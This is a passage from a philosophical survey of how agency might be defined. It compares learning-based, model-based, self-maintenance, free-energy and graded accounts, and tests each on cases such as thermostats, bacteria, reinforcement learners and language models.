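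Requiring learning no longer excludes as much as Dretske expected. Butlin notes that Dretske argued in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, because intelligence has to come from learning and artifacts don't come from learning. But a thermostat with a clock can now learn a household's schedule. If its owner keeps turning up the heating at 6 a.m., when she gets up, after a week the thermostat does this by itself. The clock's state at 6 a.m. is correlated with her getting up, and it has come to turn on the heating because of that correlation. The device appears to meet all three conditions, so an inclusive theory that adopts them would still count some thermostats as agents.

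### Learning from what happens next

Butlin's counterexample to Dretske's conditions is AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it receives a picture and assigns a probability to each category. It then receives the correct label and adjusts its internal connections to do better next time. Some pattern of activity inside it comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, it comes to produce the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore meets the conditions, but it isn't pursuing any goal.

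AlexNet learns by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the right answer for each input and the system's answers don't affect which input comes next. A reinforcement learning system receives only a score and a new input that depends partly on its last action. It may therefore have to learn that an action that scores nothing now can lead to a situation in which it can score highly.

Butlin's main example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It keeps an estimate of each action's value in each state, meaning how much reward it can expect to receive from then on. After every action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error:

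error = reward + γ × (value of the best action in the new state) − (value of the action just taken)

Here γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

Suppose a heating controller learns in this way. It loses 1 point for running the furnace from 5 to 6 a.m. and gains 10 if the room is warm at 6, when people get up. All its estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and it corrects each error completely. The first time it tries heating at 5, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −1, so its estimate for heating at 5 falls to −1. But the room is then warm at 6, and the estimate for that situation rises to 10. The next time it tries heating at 5, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − (−1) = 9, so the estimate for heating rises from −1 to 8, while the estimate for doing nothing is still zero. From then on the controller heats at 5 because doing so leads to a warm room at 6.

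Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour. He proposes that something is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to obtain more of some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

DQN is an agent by this standard and AlexNet isn't. A schedule-learning thermostat may or may not be one. It fails if it only copies its owner's settings, because each setting gives it the right answer, as a label does for AlexNet. The heating controller passes. It seems a little odd that two devices could turn on the same furnace at nearly the same time and only one of them be an agent, but Butlin thinks it matters why they do it.

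Some of his other verdicts are more surprising:

- A program that plans a route using a model its programmer supplied isn't an agent, because it hasn't learned anything. By the same reasoning, neither is a chess program that searches ahead by rules its programmers wrote.
- A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally isn't an agent, because playing one machine doesn't change the situation it faces next.
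- A language model that has only learned to predict the next word isn't an agent, because its predictions during training don't affect the text it sees afterwards. One that also learned from rewards over whole conversations might be.

Kenton and colleagues disagree with Butlin about the slot machines. When they apply their procedure to such a program, it identifies the choice of machine as a decision and the reward as its goal. This follows from their definition, since the program would switch machines if the payouts changed. Butlin's requirement seems too strict for a person who tries two slot machines and settles on the better one. She is clearly acting, though her choice doesn't affect which machines are there next time. Butlin can reply that she is an agent because she learns from later effects in the rest of her life, but that doesn't explain what this particular choice lacks.

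In a later paper, Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that some reinforcement learners are also capable of something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. These are the ones that use a model of their environment to search ahead. R-Max, an example from his earlier paper, learns where each action leads and how rewarding each situation is. It then works out the consequences of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first step of the best one. This looks a lot like the reasoning from goals and beliefs that Anscombe and the early Davidson described. Anyone who thinks that beliefs require language will deny that R-Max's tables are beliefs. But if Butlin is right, a program can do part of what the standard conception requires without being able to talk. (Dung uses Butlin's account in scoring how much agency a system has.)

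### Having a goal and failing to reach it

Butlin also uses a system's history to explain how it can go wrong. A heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts that did so. A heart can therefore malfunction, but it isn't an agent. In his view, learning can also give functions to the parts of a system, and it gives the whole system a goal when it selects outputs for what they contribute to reward over an episode.

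This helps with the disconnected heater, which could not count as a failure under the behavioural definitions. If someone cuts the wire between the learning controller and its furnace, the controller still has the goal of a warm room at 6 a.m. because of how it learned to turn the furnace on, but it is failing to reach that goal. A plain thermostat with its wire cut has a function it isn't performing, much like a heart that has stopped. Both descriptions seem reasonable, and neither depends on anyone choosing to treat the devices as if they had desires.

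It also means that a frozen policy, which no longer learns, can be an agent. Butlin is somewhat attracted to the view that only systems that can still learn are agents, but he prefers to define agents as things that perform actions. The outputs of a frozen policy still result from the right kind of learning, so they are actions. He adds that a learner becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

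### Agents that model the outcomes of their actions

A stricter requirement is that an agent must represent what would happen if it acted in different ways. In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) argues that the essential property of agents is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions. A "functional kind" here is a group whose members share what they do, whatever they are made of. Davoody Beni calls the definition inclusive because it covers both natural and artificial agents, but it excludes systems too simple to make such models. A thermostat, for example, doesn't represent what would happen if it left the heater off.

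*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* similarly requires an agent to be able to build a model of the world, use it to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the best expected result. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus when there is an 80% chance of rain. Getting wet is worth −10 and exercise is worth 5, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't. The expected value of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and she should take the bus if its expected value is higher.

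Davoody Beni's conditions don't require learning. A chess program that searches ahead and compares the results of many possible moves therefore appears to meet them, even if its programmers wrote every rule it uses, though Butlin would not classify it as an agent. Butlin also counts as agents some learners that never represent where their actions lead. Some of these just record how many points they eventually got after each action and repeat the actions with the best average. Davoody Beni's definition seems to exclude them.

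It is less clear whether a frozen go policy that doesn't search ahead meets these requirements, since it might seem just to look up an answer for each position. The quantum paper argues that nobody could store a table large enough to choose well in a complicated world, because even the walk to campus would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays and aims. It concludes that a system that succeeds in many different circumstances must contain a model "in effect". The paper cites a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues that a system able to carry out long tasks in complex environments must have an accurate predictive model of them.

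If so, a good go policy may contain a model even though it never visibly consults one. But then it is hard to say how little counts as a model. A thermostat's rule only makes sense if "on" warms the room, so one could say it contains a one-line model. The paper can answer that a thermostat never compares heating the room with not heating it. But the go policy may not compare moves either, and may only have connections that favour good ones. The paper accepts that the difference between looking up an answer and modelling is a matter of degree, at least for systems that aren't purely quantum.

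### Four cases compared

The table shows whether each system, considered apart from its designers, meets each requirement. None of these works discusses a schedule-learning thermostat, so the entries for it come from applying the requirements to it.

| Case | Would adapt if its effects changed | Learned what its signals indicate | Learned from later effects | Models outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
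| Plain thermostat | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Thermostat that learns a schedule | Not an agent, if it learns only when people are home | Agent | Agent only if it learns what heating leads to | Agent only if it compares heating with not heating |
| Frozen policy | Generally not an agent | Agent | Agent | Depends on whether it contains a model |
| Policy in training | Agent, if the training counts as part of it | Becomes an agent as it learns | Becomes an agent as it learns | Depends on whether it contains a model |

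All four columns exclude the plain thermostat, which the feedback criterion and the intentional stance could not exclude. They differ most on the frozen policy. Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system would adapt now, so a program that has finished learning generally fails, and one that hasn't learned anything yet can pass. Butlin asks how a system came to behave as it does, so he gives the opposite answer in both cases.

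### Innate behaviour and where a history begins

The main drawback of requiring learning is that innate behaviour no longer counts as action. A young spider builds its first web without having learned how. Its movements are complicated and serve an obvious purpose, and it adjusts them to the twigs it finds. Dretske and Butlin would not count building that web as an action unless learning contributed to it. They can still count the spider as an agent if it learns other things, but most people would probably say that building the web was one of its clearest actions.

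Butlin writes that it would count in favour of his proposal if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms didn't, but he leaves testing this for further work. An animal that never learned from the later effects of its actions would be a problem for the proposal, and simpler animals are more likely to be like this.

The adaptation test is easier for the spider to pass in one respect, because it doesn't require past learning. If the spider would change how it builds when its usual method stopped catching flies, it passes even on its first day. If it wouldn't, one can take its evolution into account, as with the spinal reflex, but then the scarlet gilia passes too.

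The verdict can therefore depend on how much of a system's past one includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer built from a blueprint. If an observer considers the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct, their procedure identifies the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. If she leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If she leaves out only the readings, the goal becomes a particular kind of thermometer. The researchers find all three results reasonable and accept that what counts as a decision depends on the variables included.

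Butlin faces the same difficulty with copies. Suppose one program learns a game by reinforcement, and engineers then use supervised learning to train a second program to make exactly the same moves. Butlin says the original is an agent and the copy isn't, because the process that shaped the copy was not sensitive to what its moves led to. But the original's training was sensitive to this, and without that training the copy would play differently. To exclude the copy, Butlin has to start its history with the copying. He justifies this by saying that the effects of the moves influenced the copy only through its training data.

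He also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. It would walk out of the swamp and ask for directions, but for a while none of this would be action. Philosophers disagree about whether that is absurd, but the case will never arise. Bacteria are a more practical problem for an inclusive theory. If a bacterium's swimming rule comes entirely from natural selection, a theory that requires individual learning excludes the bacterium for much the same reason it excludes the thermostat. Counting the bacterium but not the thermostat requires a difference between them that doesn't depend on learning. The most obvious one is that the bacterium dies if it stops finding food.

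## Requiring that the goal be the system's own survival

Unlike a bacterium that finds no food, a thermostat that fails to warm the room goes on existing. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) base their definition of agency on this kind of difference. They suggest that in ordinary and scientific usage, an agent is at least a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. They derive three conditions from this description and count anything that meets all three as an agent.

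### Three conditions

The individuality condition requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. Gas in a container doesn't do this, because the container holds it together. A table, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think most robots are similar, in that people call a robot one thing because its parts are joined and it performs well by the designer's standards. They argue that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This shows only that some agents must mark themselves off, since the others could get their boundaries from those that do.

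The condition of interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of its activity. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements. (The soaring bird caused the same trouble for the 1943 definition of purpose.) Statistical measures of influence don't work well either, since someone who dives off a cliff falls in much the same way as someone who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that the system sometimes changes the terms on which it interacts with its environment. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and Q the conditions that govern how they affect each other:

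- change in S = F(S, E), given Q
- change in E = G(S, E), given Q
- change in p = H(S), where p is some of the conditions in Q

The first two lines treat the system and the environment alike. The third, which applies only at certain times, breaks the symmetry. While the diver stands on the cliff, the ground holds her up. A few muscle movements change that condition, and gravity does the rest. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that it is often the modeller who decides what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable. (Abel and colleagues later reused these requirements to argue that agency depends on a frame.)

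The normativity condition requires a system to regulate its activity by a norm that comes from the system itself, not from an observer's opinion of how well it is doing. An agent can fail to meet its own norm, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature.

The first five rows of this table give the paper's own verdicts, and the last two apply its conditions to cases it doesn't discuss.

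| Case | Marks itself off | Source of the activity | Norm of its own | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell exchanging water passively | Yes | No | Yes, if the exchange benefits it | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No, as far as the tremor goes |
| Kitten that its mother warms | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes | No, as far as the warming goes |
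| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Arguably | No | No |
| Chess program | No | Arguably | No | No |

### Why the bacterium passes

In a living cell, all three features come from the same organization. The bacterium's chemical reactions build its membrane and supply one another with ingredients, and few of them would continue without the membrane and the rest of the network. So the network sets its own boundary. It would also fall apart without energy from outside, so some surroundings are good for it and others are bad, regardless of what anyone thinks.

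The bacterium swims up a sugar gradient by changing how often its flagella, the rotating threads that propel it, reverse direction. It doesn't have to know where it is. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it can detect only a concentration that rises and falls over time. Even so, it usually ends up where there is more sugar, which feeds the reactions that keep it alive and swimming. Unlike Bennett's and Butlin's accounts, theirs doesn't require the bacterium's behaviour to be varied or learned.

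The full definition replaces the three conditions with a description of how such a system works:

1. It is a network of processes. Each depends on at least one of the others and supports at least one of the others, and each would run down by itself.
2. The network needs certain conditions that depend on its environment.
3. The system changes its interaction with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of its own processes.

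An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet this requirement. Its metal strip and switch don't keep each other in existence, and its norm of 65°F comes from the dial. If someone disconnects the heater and the room cools to 50°F, the only unmet norm is the householder's. A bacterium in a dish without sugar, by contrast, is failing to meet a norm of its own and will eventually die.

The definition also rules out the marble in a bowl, which Nagel found hard to exclude. The marble stays at the bottom because it has reached equilibrium and needs to do nothing to remain there, whereas a bacterium in equilibrium with its surroundings is dead. Barandiaran (2025) generalizes this contrast in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, arguing that goals take the place of equilibria in autonomous systems.

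### What the definition costs

Neither a chess program nor a frozen go policy qualifies, however well it plays, because losing a game does nothing to it. Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers shouldn't treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms from outside, such as optimizing an externally fixed function. That describes most of what people call artificial agents. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a lot is still missing before anyone can build an artificial agent.

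The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to mean that artificial systems aren't capable of even minimal agency, partly because it reads the definition as requiring metabolism. That seems too strong, because the definition refers to processes of any kind, and the paper lists patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, and social habits as possible examples. On the paper's account, being alive is enough for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its interaction with its environment, but not necessary. The paper also treats very simple cell-like systems as clear examples of agents, and chemists were already making some of these in the laboratory, so the first artificial agent by this definition may be a droplet with a membrane.

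Defenders can reply that excluding the chess program isn't a flaw in the requirement, because a system can be good at a task without being an agent. A pocket calculator is better at sums than nearly everyone, and few people think this brings it closer to being an agent. On the defenders' view, the chess program isn't an agent because nothing could go well or badly for it.

Dung demands that a theory of agency be neutral about a system's origin and material. Taken literally, the 2009 definition meets this demand. It doesn't restrict the material, and a bacterium that formed by chance in a swamp would be an agent immediately, unlike Butlin's human replica. But the definition isn't neutral about whether a system keeps itself going, and critics can reasonably ask why that should decide whether something acts.

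Suppose two robots tidy a house in the same way, but one also repairs its own joints well enough to satisfy the definition. The definition makes something an agent only with respect to a particular interaction with its environment, so this robot would be an agent when it repaired its joints but perhaps not when it picked up socks. Yet most people would call picking up socks its action. To say that a person acts when she picks up socks, a defender of the definition needs to find something of hers that tidying maintains, such as a habit or her idea of herself as a tidy person.

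### Flames, storms and a cabin in the snow

A candle flame melts wax, the wick draws up the liquid, and the heat turns it into vapour, which burns. The hot air rises and draws in fresh oxygen. None of these processes would last long without the others. Even the third part of the definition doesn't clearly exclude the flame, because melting the wax changes how fuel reaches the flame and helps keep it burning.

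The flame lacks adaptivity, a stricter requirement that Di Paolo introduced in 2005. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) quote his definition in full in *The Problem of Meaning*. Roughly, an adaptive system close to the limit of what it can survive responds differently depending on whether it is moving towards that limit or away from it, and acts to slow or reverse any movement towards it. Suppose a bacterium dies if its energy store falls below 10 units, and now has 15. If the store is falling, an adaptive bacterium changes direction, and if the store is rising, it carries on. A flame in a draught may shrink and go out, or it may recover, but it has no separate response to shrinking that would make recovery more likely.

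So something can maintain itself without being an agent. A flame doesn't qualify because it doesn't regulate the activity that keeps it burning. A thermostat does regulate the temperature of a room, but its survival doesn't depend on the result. A hurricane fails for the same reason as the flame. It draws its energy from warm, moist air over the sea and weakens over land, but it has no mechanism for steering itself back out to sea.

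In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) proposes that an entity is a pattern in which every part makes every other part more probable. Living organisms have this property, since part of one is rarely found without the rest. Soap bubbles have it too, but Biehl doesn't count them as agents, because an agent must also perceive, act and pursue goals.

A system can, though, combine the flame's self-maintenance with the thermostat's regulation. In a cabin where it is −20°F outside and the thermostat's electronics stop working below 10°F, the thermostat keeps the furnace running, the furnace keeps the room warm, and the warm room keeps the thermostat working. Each process depends on another and would stop without it. When the room cools, the system burns more fuel, which also protects the thermostat. The thermostat could easily have an extra circuit that responds faster when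 the temperature is falling. The heating system then seems to satisfy both the 2009 definition and Di Paolo's requirement.

Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that the system has its own norm only in a very thin sense. The system needs to stay above 10°F, but it regulates the room to 65°F because somebody chose that number. This is true, though turning the dial down to 12°F would remove the difference. They could also answer that the regulation must involve the system as a whole, as they require in a footnote. They count a part that applies a fixed norm regardless of the system's current state as an outside constraint on the system.

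That would exclude the cabin, but it may also exclude some organisms. Barandiaran and colleagues say they don't yet know how to classify a reflex, which helps an animal survive but works independently of the rest of the animal. Their example of an agent is a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. If another bacterium followed the same chemical whether it was starving or well fed, its swimming would be more like a reflex, and it might not be an agent.

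### An octopus and a robot

A mother octopus typically guards her eggs without eating and dies around the time they hatch. She drives off predators and keeps fresh water flowing over the eggs. This looks like action if anything an octopus does is action, but it doesn't help keep her alive.

One reply is that survival isn't the only thing that can ground a norm. Kiverstein and colleagues give the example of a smoking habit, which depends on processes in the brain, the muscles and the surroundings, and fades if the smoker stops lighting cigarettes. Smoking therefore sustains the habit, although it may kill the smoker. Barandiaran and colleagues also allow psychological and cultural norms. Such norms could explain how a soldier who dies for a cause is acting, if his commitment to the cause is part of what he maintains. The reply doesn't help much with the octopus, who guards her eggs only once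 and has no habit to keep up.

A defender could say that the octopus is an agent when she hunts but not when she guards her eggs. This resembles what Butlin would have to say about the young spider's first web, and it is just as hard to believe. Or the defender could treat the octopus's lineage as the system that maintains itself. The guarding would then have a purpose, but the mother would be only part of an agent.

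Including habits also brings some machines closer to meeting the requirement. Suppose a thermostat learns to warm the bedroom at 6 a.m. The warmth wakes its owner, and when she gets up, that confirms the schedule. If the heating stopped for a few weeks, the schedule would disappear. The pattern sustains itself, much as the smoker's does. But the thermostat does nothing to protect the pattern when something threatens it, so it still isn't adaptive.

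A robot that recharges its battery and replaces its worn parts is harder to exclude. Its movements keep the battery charged, the charge powers the repairs, and the repairs keep it able to move. It returns to the charger when the battery is low, and would stop working if it didn't. An engineer chose the battery level at which it turns back, but the definition is about how a system works now, not where its responses came from.

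A better objection is that someone can switch the robot off for a year and then switch it on again, whereas most cells decay if their chemistry stops. But this is a matter of degree, because some bacteria form spores that can survive for years with almost no activity. Another difference is that the robot gets its spare parts from a factory, while the bacterium makes its own. If the robot could also make its parts, it would be hard to deny that it met the definition. The definition doesn't require intelligence, so it would count a self-repairing machine that could only look for scrap metal as an agent, but not the best chess program.

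### Keeping a boundary as a kind of inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle also begins with things that keep themselves separate from their surroundings. It describes them as if they made inferences about the outside world and acted on those inferences.

In Kiverstein and colleagues' account, a living thing keeps returning to a limited range of states. A human body stays within a few degrees of the same temperature, and a fish stays in water. A sensory state is technically "surprising" if it is improbable for that kind of system, as being on dry land is for a fish. The system can't calculate surprise directly, because that would mean considering every possible cause of what it senses. But it can keep down free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. It can do this by changing its internal state to fit the world (perceptual inference) or by changing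 the world to fit its expectations (active inference).

In simple cases, free energy is mostly a weighted sum of squared errors. Suppose that a thermostat has an internal estimate of the room's temperature and "expects" the room to be at 65°F. Leaving out a constant:

F = ½ × [a × (reading − estimate)² + b × (estimate − 65)²]

The weight a sets how much the sensor reading counts, and b how much the expected temperature counts. Suppose a is 1, b is 9 and the reading is 60°F. If the estimate is also 60°F, F is 112.5. An estimate of 64.5°F reduces F to its minimum for that reading, 11.25. F can fall further only if the reading changes, so the system turns on the heater, as though it believed the room was warm despite the reading and were making that belief true. Once the room reaches 65°F, the estimate can be 65°F as well, and F is zero.

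This description covers far more than living things. Kiverstein and colleagues report that researchers have applied it to governors, pendulums and even pebbles. If fitting the description were enough for agency, we would over-attribute agency as badly as in the marble case.

### A steam governor that seems to infer

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, tested what the description amounts to by applying it to the Watt governor. The governor's arms swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up, and this gradually closes the steam valve. Near the engine's steady speed, ordinary mechanics gives this equation:

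rate of change of engine speed = −c × (arm angle − balanced angle)

Here c is a constant that depends on the engine and the geometry of the arms. Baltieri and colleagues then derived the same equation a second way, starting from a model of the engine written as if from the governor's point of view. In this model, the governor "observes" the angle of its arms, and hidden states of the engine produce that angle and tend to return it to its balanced value. A system that acts to minimize free energy under this model follows a rule that matches the equation from mechanics.

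The match depends on some convenient assumptions. The derivation assumes an expectation of balance so strong that the estimate immediately settles on the balanced angle, leaving action as the only way to reduce the error. With a weak expectation, the same kind of model describes something that estimates but never acts. The governor's supposed confidence in its observations and the supposed effect of its actions are also chosen to give the right value of c. The derivation therefore shows that someone can describe the governor as an agent, but gives no evidence that the governor contains anything like a belief.

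Baltieri and colleagues themselves call it a category mistake to look for the model inside the governor, because the uncertainties in the model belong to the scientist. Similarly, Coulomb's law describes the force between two electrons, but that doesn't mean an electron measures its distance from the other and calculates how hard to push. They still think the mathematics is useful for connecting ideas from biology, engineering and psychology.

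They also note that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They suggest that the 2009 condition of interactional asymmetry might settle which is the agent, but leave this for later work. Interactional asymmetry may not settle the question, because the modeller can often choose what counts as a condition. The definition's other requirements are more decisive, because neither the engine nor the governor maintains itself.

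*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) accepts that the governor doesn't have a model of its environment but says that, to an observer, it is one. It suggests that brains may really have models, which could explain imagination and voluntary action. As a practical test, it proposes that scientists may say a system has a model if this leads them to testable predictions they wouldn't otherwise have made. The governor fails this test because describing it as making inferences only reproduces an equation that engineers already had.

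### Pendulums and planners

Kiverstein and colleagues are more optimistic about the free energy principle. They ask how to build an artificial system that is the source of its own values, which they call the problem of meaning. A system that knows many things has to work out which of them matter now, and it can't search through them all each time. An organism's needs settle much of this. Food, for example, matters to it when it is hungry. Since it is very hard to build a machine with a metabolism, they favour robots that acquire self-sustaining habits, which would make some situations better or worse for the robot itself.

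They agree that minimizing free energy isn't enough for this. Two pendulums on the same beam gradually synchronize, and one can describe each as inferring the other's motion, but neither can change how it relates to the other. They call this "mere" active inference. In "adaptive" active inference, a system compares possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. This favours actions that bring about preferred outcomes and actions that provide information. Their example is Tschantz and colleagues' simulated bacterium, which switches between swimming straight and tumbling in a new direction. It tumbles when it expects little benefit from swimming on, and by tumbling it learns what tumbling does.

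This distinction excludes pendulums and plain thermostats, but it doesn't separate systems that maintain themselves from those that don't. A heating controller could compare plans for the night and briefly run the furnace to find out how fast the room warms up. It would then choose actions both for their results and for the information they provide, although a cold room would do it no harm. Kiverstein and colleagues can answer that an agent must also be autonomous, meaning it has a network of processes that keep one another going, but then the autonomy requirement excludes the controller, not the original distinction.

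A real bacterium also may not compare plans. If it follows one simple rule about rising and falling concentrations, saying that it chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy is open to the same criticism as saying that the governor infers. The bacterium may be an agent because it keeps itself alive, but the simulation gives no other reason to think so.

Aguilera and others object that the mathematics of the free energy principle applies only when the influences between a system and its environment are symmetrical. If so, it can't describe a system that meets the asymmetry condition. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that every model is an idealization, and that a real system can break the model's assumptions briefly and still fit them on average over a long time. This is a fair defence of using the model to predict behaviour, but it is less convincing as a defence of using it to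 explain agency, because the short periods when the assumptions fail would be exactly when the system was acting.

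## Treating agency as a matter of degree

If agency comes in degrees, a thermostat might have a little, a dog much more, and an adult human more still. This view is attractive because nobody has to find the exact point where agency begins, but its proponents have to say what a system with more agency has more of. Some writers place every system on a single scale. Others propose several dimensions, so that one system can have more agency than another in one respect and less in another.

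### Ranking systems by how to change their behaviour

The biologist Michael Levin offers a single scale. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, ranks systems by what an outsider has to do to change their behaviour. He calls this the axis of persuadability and marks four points on it:

- To change what a mechanical clock does, someone has to alter its parts, and needs to know a lot about how they work.
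- To change what a thermostat or a similar circuit does, she only has to change its set point. She doesn't need to know how the device will reach the new one.
- An animal that learns will respond to rewards and punishments. Its trainer doesn't need to know how its brain stores what it has learned.
- A human being may change her plans, and even her values, because of a good argument.

At each step, the outsider needs to know less and the system does more on its own. Levin's example is a pigeon that has to distinguish videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. Nobody could make it do this by controlling its neurons one at a time, but a trainer can teach it with rewards.

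Levin thinks experiments, not philosophy, should settle where a system belongs on the scale of agency. Experimenters try several methods and see which gives them the most prediction and control for the least effort. They waste time on a system's parts if they place it too low, and if they place it too high, they attribute hopes and dreams to thermostats and predict nothing new. He doesn't credit a thermos flask with knowing whether to keep a drink hot or cold, because thermodynamics already explains what it does. Other systems may belong higher than people expect. In computer models, networks of genes that switch one another on and off can learn associations, so doctors might one day train cells with a sequence of drugs instead of editing their genes.

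This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but the emphasis on control makes including the thermostat easier to defend. An engineer can predict a thermostat from its switching rule without mentioning a goal. But if the engineer wants a warmer room, changing the set temperature is much easier than rewiring the device.

Levin's ranking seems to depend partly on how the manufacturer built the device's case. If a thermostat were sealed at 65°F with no dial, someone would have to open it to change its target, as with a clock, even though it would regulate the room as well as any other thermostat. An alarm clock has a knob for setting the alarm but regulates nothing. Levin could reasonably answer that the ranking depends on whether a system contains a set point that guides corrections. The scale would then measure how a system works inside, and ease of control would only be evidence of that.

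Language models are a problem at the other end of the scale. People can change what a chatbot does by giving it an argument in plain English, the method Levin associates with humans. By that test alone, the chatbot would rank above a dog. Levin requires the argument to change the system's motivation and commitments, and an argument in a prompt may affect only the rest of that conversation. But the four points on the axis don't specify how deep or lasting the change has to be.

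Levin also compares systems by how far their goals extend in space and time. A microbe follows the gradient around it, and a rat can't care about what will happen in the next town in two months, but a person can devote her life to the future of the planet. The thermostat ranks low on this measure because its goal concerns one room in the present.

### Does gradual change leave a little agency everywhere?

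Levin argues that real goals must have evolved from very simple versions, and that a circuit that holds something steady is a good candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. This is his reply to the objection he expects, that thermostats don't have goals. He also thinks looking for a sharp line between agents and non-agents is hopeless. Parents without real preferences didn't suddenly have offspring that had them, and engineers can now combine living cells and machinery in almost any proportion. Even if a person with 5% electronics is an agent and a robot with 5% living brain cells isn't, no percentage in between seems like the right place to draw the line.

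This is a good argument against a sharp line, but it doesn't show that everything has at least a little agency. A child learns to read gradually, and there may be no first day on which she can read, but it doesn't follow that she could read slightly at birth. Levin therefore needs a separate reason to say that the thermostat has any agency. His reason is that it stores a target and uses energy to reach it, which is the feedback criterion again.

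Levin's scale may also have no zero. He writes that a kind of minimal goal-directedness "permeates all of physics", which suggests that even a falling stone has some. We can still rank things on a scale without a zero, but we can't use it to explain why anything isn't an agent. The lack of a zero also undermines the comparison with hydrogen, because hydrogen is the simplest atom, but there are simpler things that aren't atoms.

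Levin probably wouldn't mind, because he thinks people should ask how much agency a system has and what kind. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, which uses the same axis, argues that overestimating a system's agency is no worse than underestimating it, since both make people less effective at dealing with the system. That may be true for someone trying to control a system, but it doesn't help determine whether a theory of agency is correct.

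Other single scales start at different points. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* describes five levels, the lowest of which is being alive, so thermostats are not on the scale. *The Embodied Hijack* adapts a framework that puts thermostats and large language models on the lowest level, as systems that turn inputs into outputs and have no stake in their own persistence. Bacteria are one level up because they maintain their own boundaries.

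Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a scale with Barandiaran and colleagues' minimal agency at the bottom and the standard conception at the top. The levels in between could include systems that keep track of objects and work out what others are trying to do with them. Longin claims that all kinds of AI system reach the bottom level, partly because programmers gave them goals. But Barandiaran and colleagues required a system's norms to come from the system itself, so Longin has weakened the requirement for the bottom level without saying so.

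### Dung's five dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replaces the single scale with an agency profile, which gives a system separate scores on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Minimal level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | The system aims for certain states in many situations and keeps them up despite disturbance | It chooses actions by working out how good their outcomes would be |
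| Autonomy | It starts its own behaviour | It also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge, and can develop new goals |
| Efficacy | It controls something itself, though a human supervises or helps (Dung calls this low) | It acts successfully on the physical world without human help or monitoring |
| Planning | It has learned to value things for what they lead to, as Butlin requires | It makes coherent plans over long periods |
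| Intentionality | No separate minimal level | It has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them |

The higher level of goal-directedness excludes habits. A rat may press a lever because pressing has produced food before, or because it expects food and wants some. Experimenters can tell which by making the food unpleasant away from the lever, then seeing whether the rat still presses. If it presses as often as before, it was probably acting from habit.

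Dung illustrates autonomy by contrasting animals and video-game characters, which act without being asked, with televisions and ChatGPT, which act only when someone activates them. Cats score highly because they also acquire new preferences during their lives. He accepts that low efficacy diminishes the agency of people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, although they may score highly on everything else.

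Intentionality is roughly what the standard conception requires. The profile therefore covers both sides of the dispute, because it places that requirement at the top of one dimension and ordinary feedback at the bottom of another.

Dung treats goal-directedness as the most basic dimension. A robot that moves entirely at random may start its own movements and knock things over without help, but its independence serves no goal. He therefore holds that a system without minimal goal-directedness scores zero on every other dimension and isn't an agent. He also holds that minimal goal-directedness is enough to make a system an agent.

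Dung excludes the pocket calculator on the grounds that it doesn't continuously seek out or maintain any state. If someone presses 7 instead of 1, it adds 7 and does nothing to correct the mistake. Dung also follows Dennett in holding that a system has a goal if attributing the goal helps people predict, understand or control it. That test alone wouldn't exclude the calculator, since "it wants to display the right answer" predicts the results of billions of sums.

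He is more generous to language models, which he says people can best predict by attributing to them the goal of predicting text accurately. A model does not clearly maintain any state when it supplies a single word. Over a longer answer, its earlier words become part of its input, and it may recover if someone inserts a mistake. This makes it more goal-directed than the calculator, but the goal is then something like producing a coherent answer rather than predicting text accurately.

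### Six virtues

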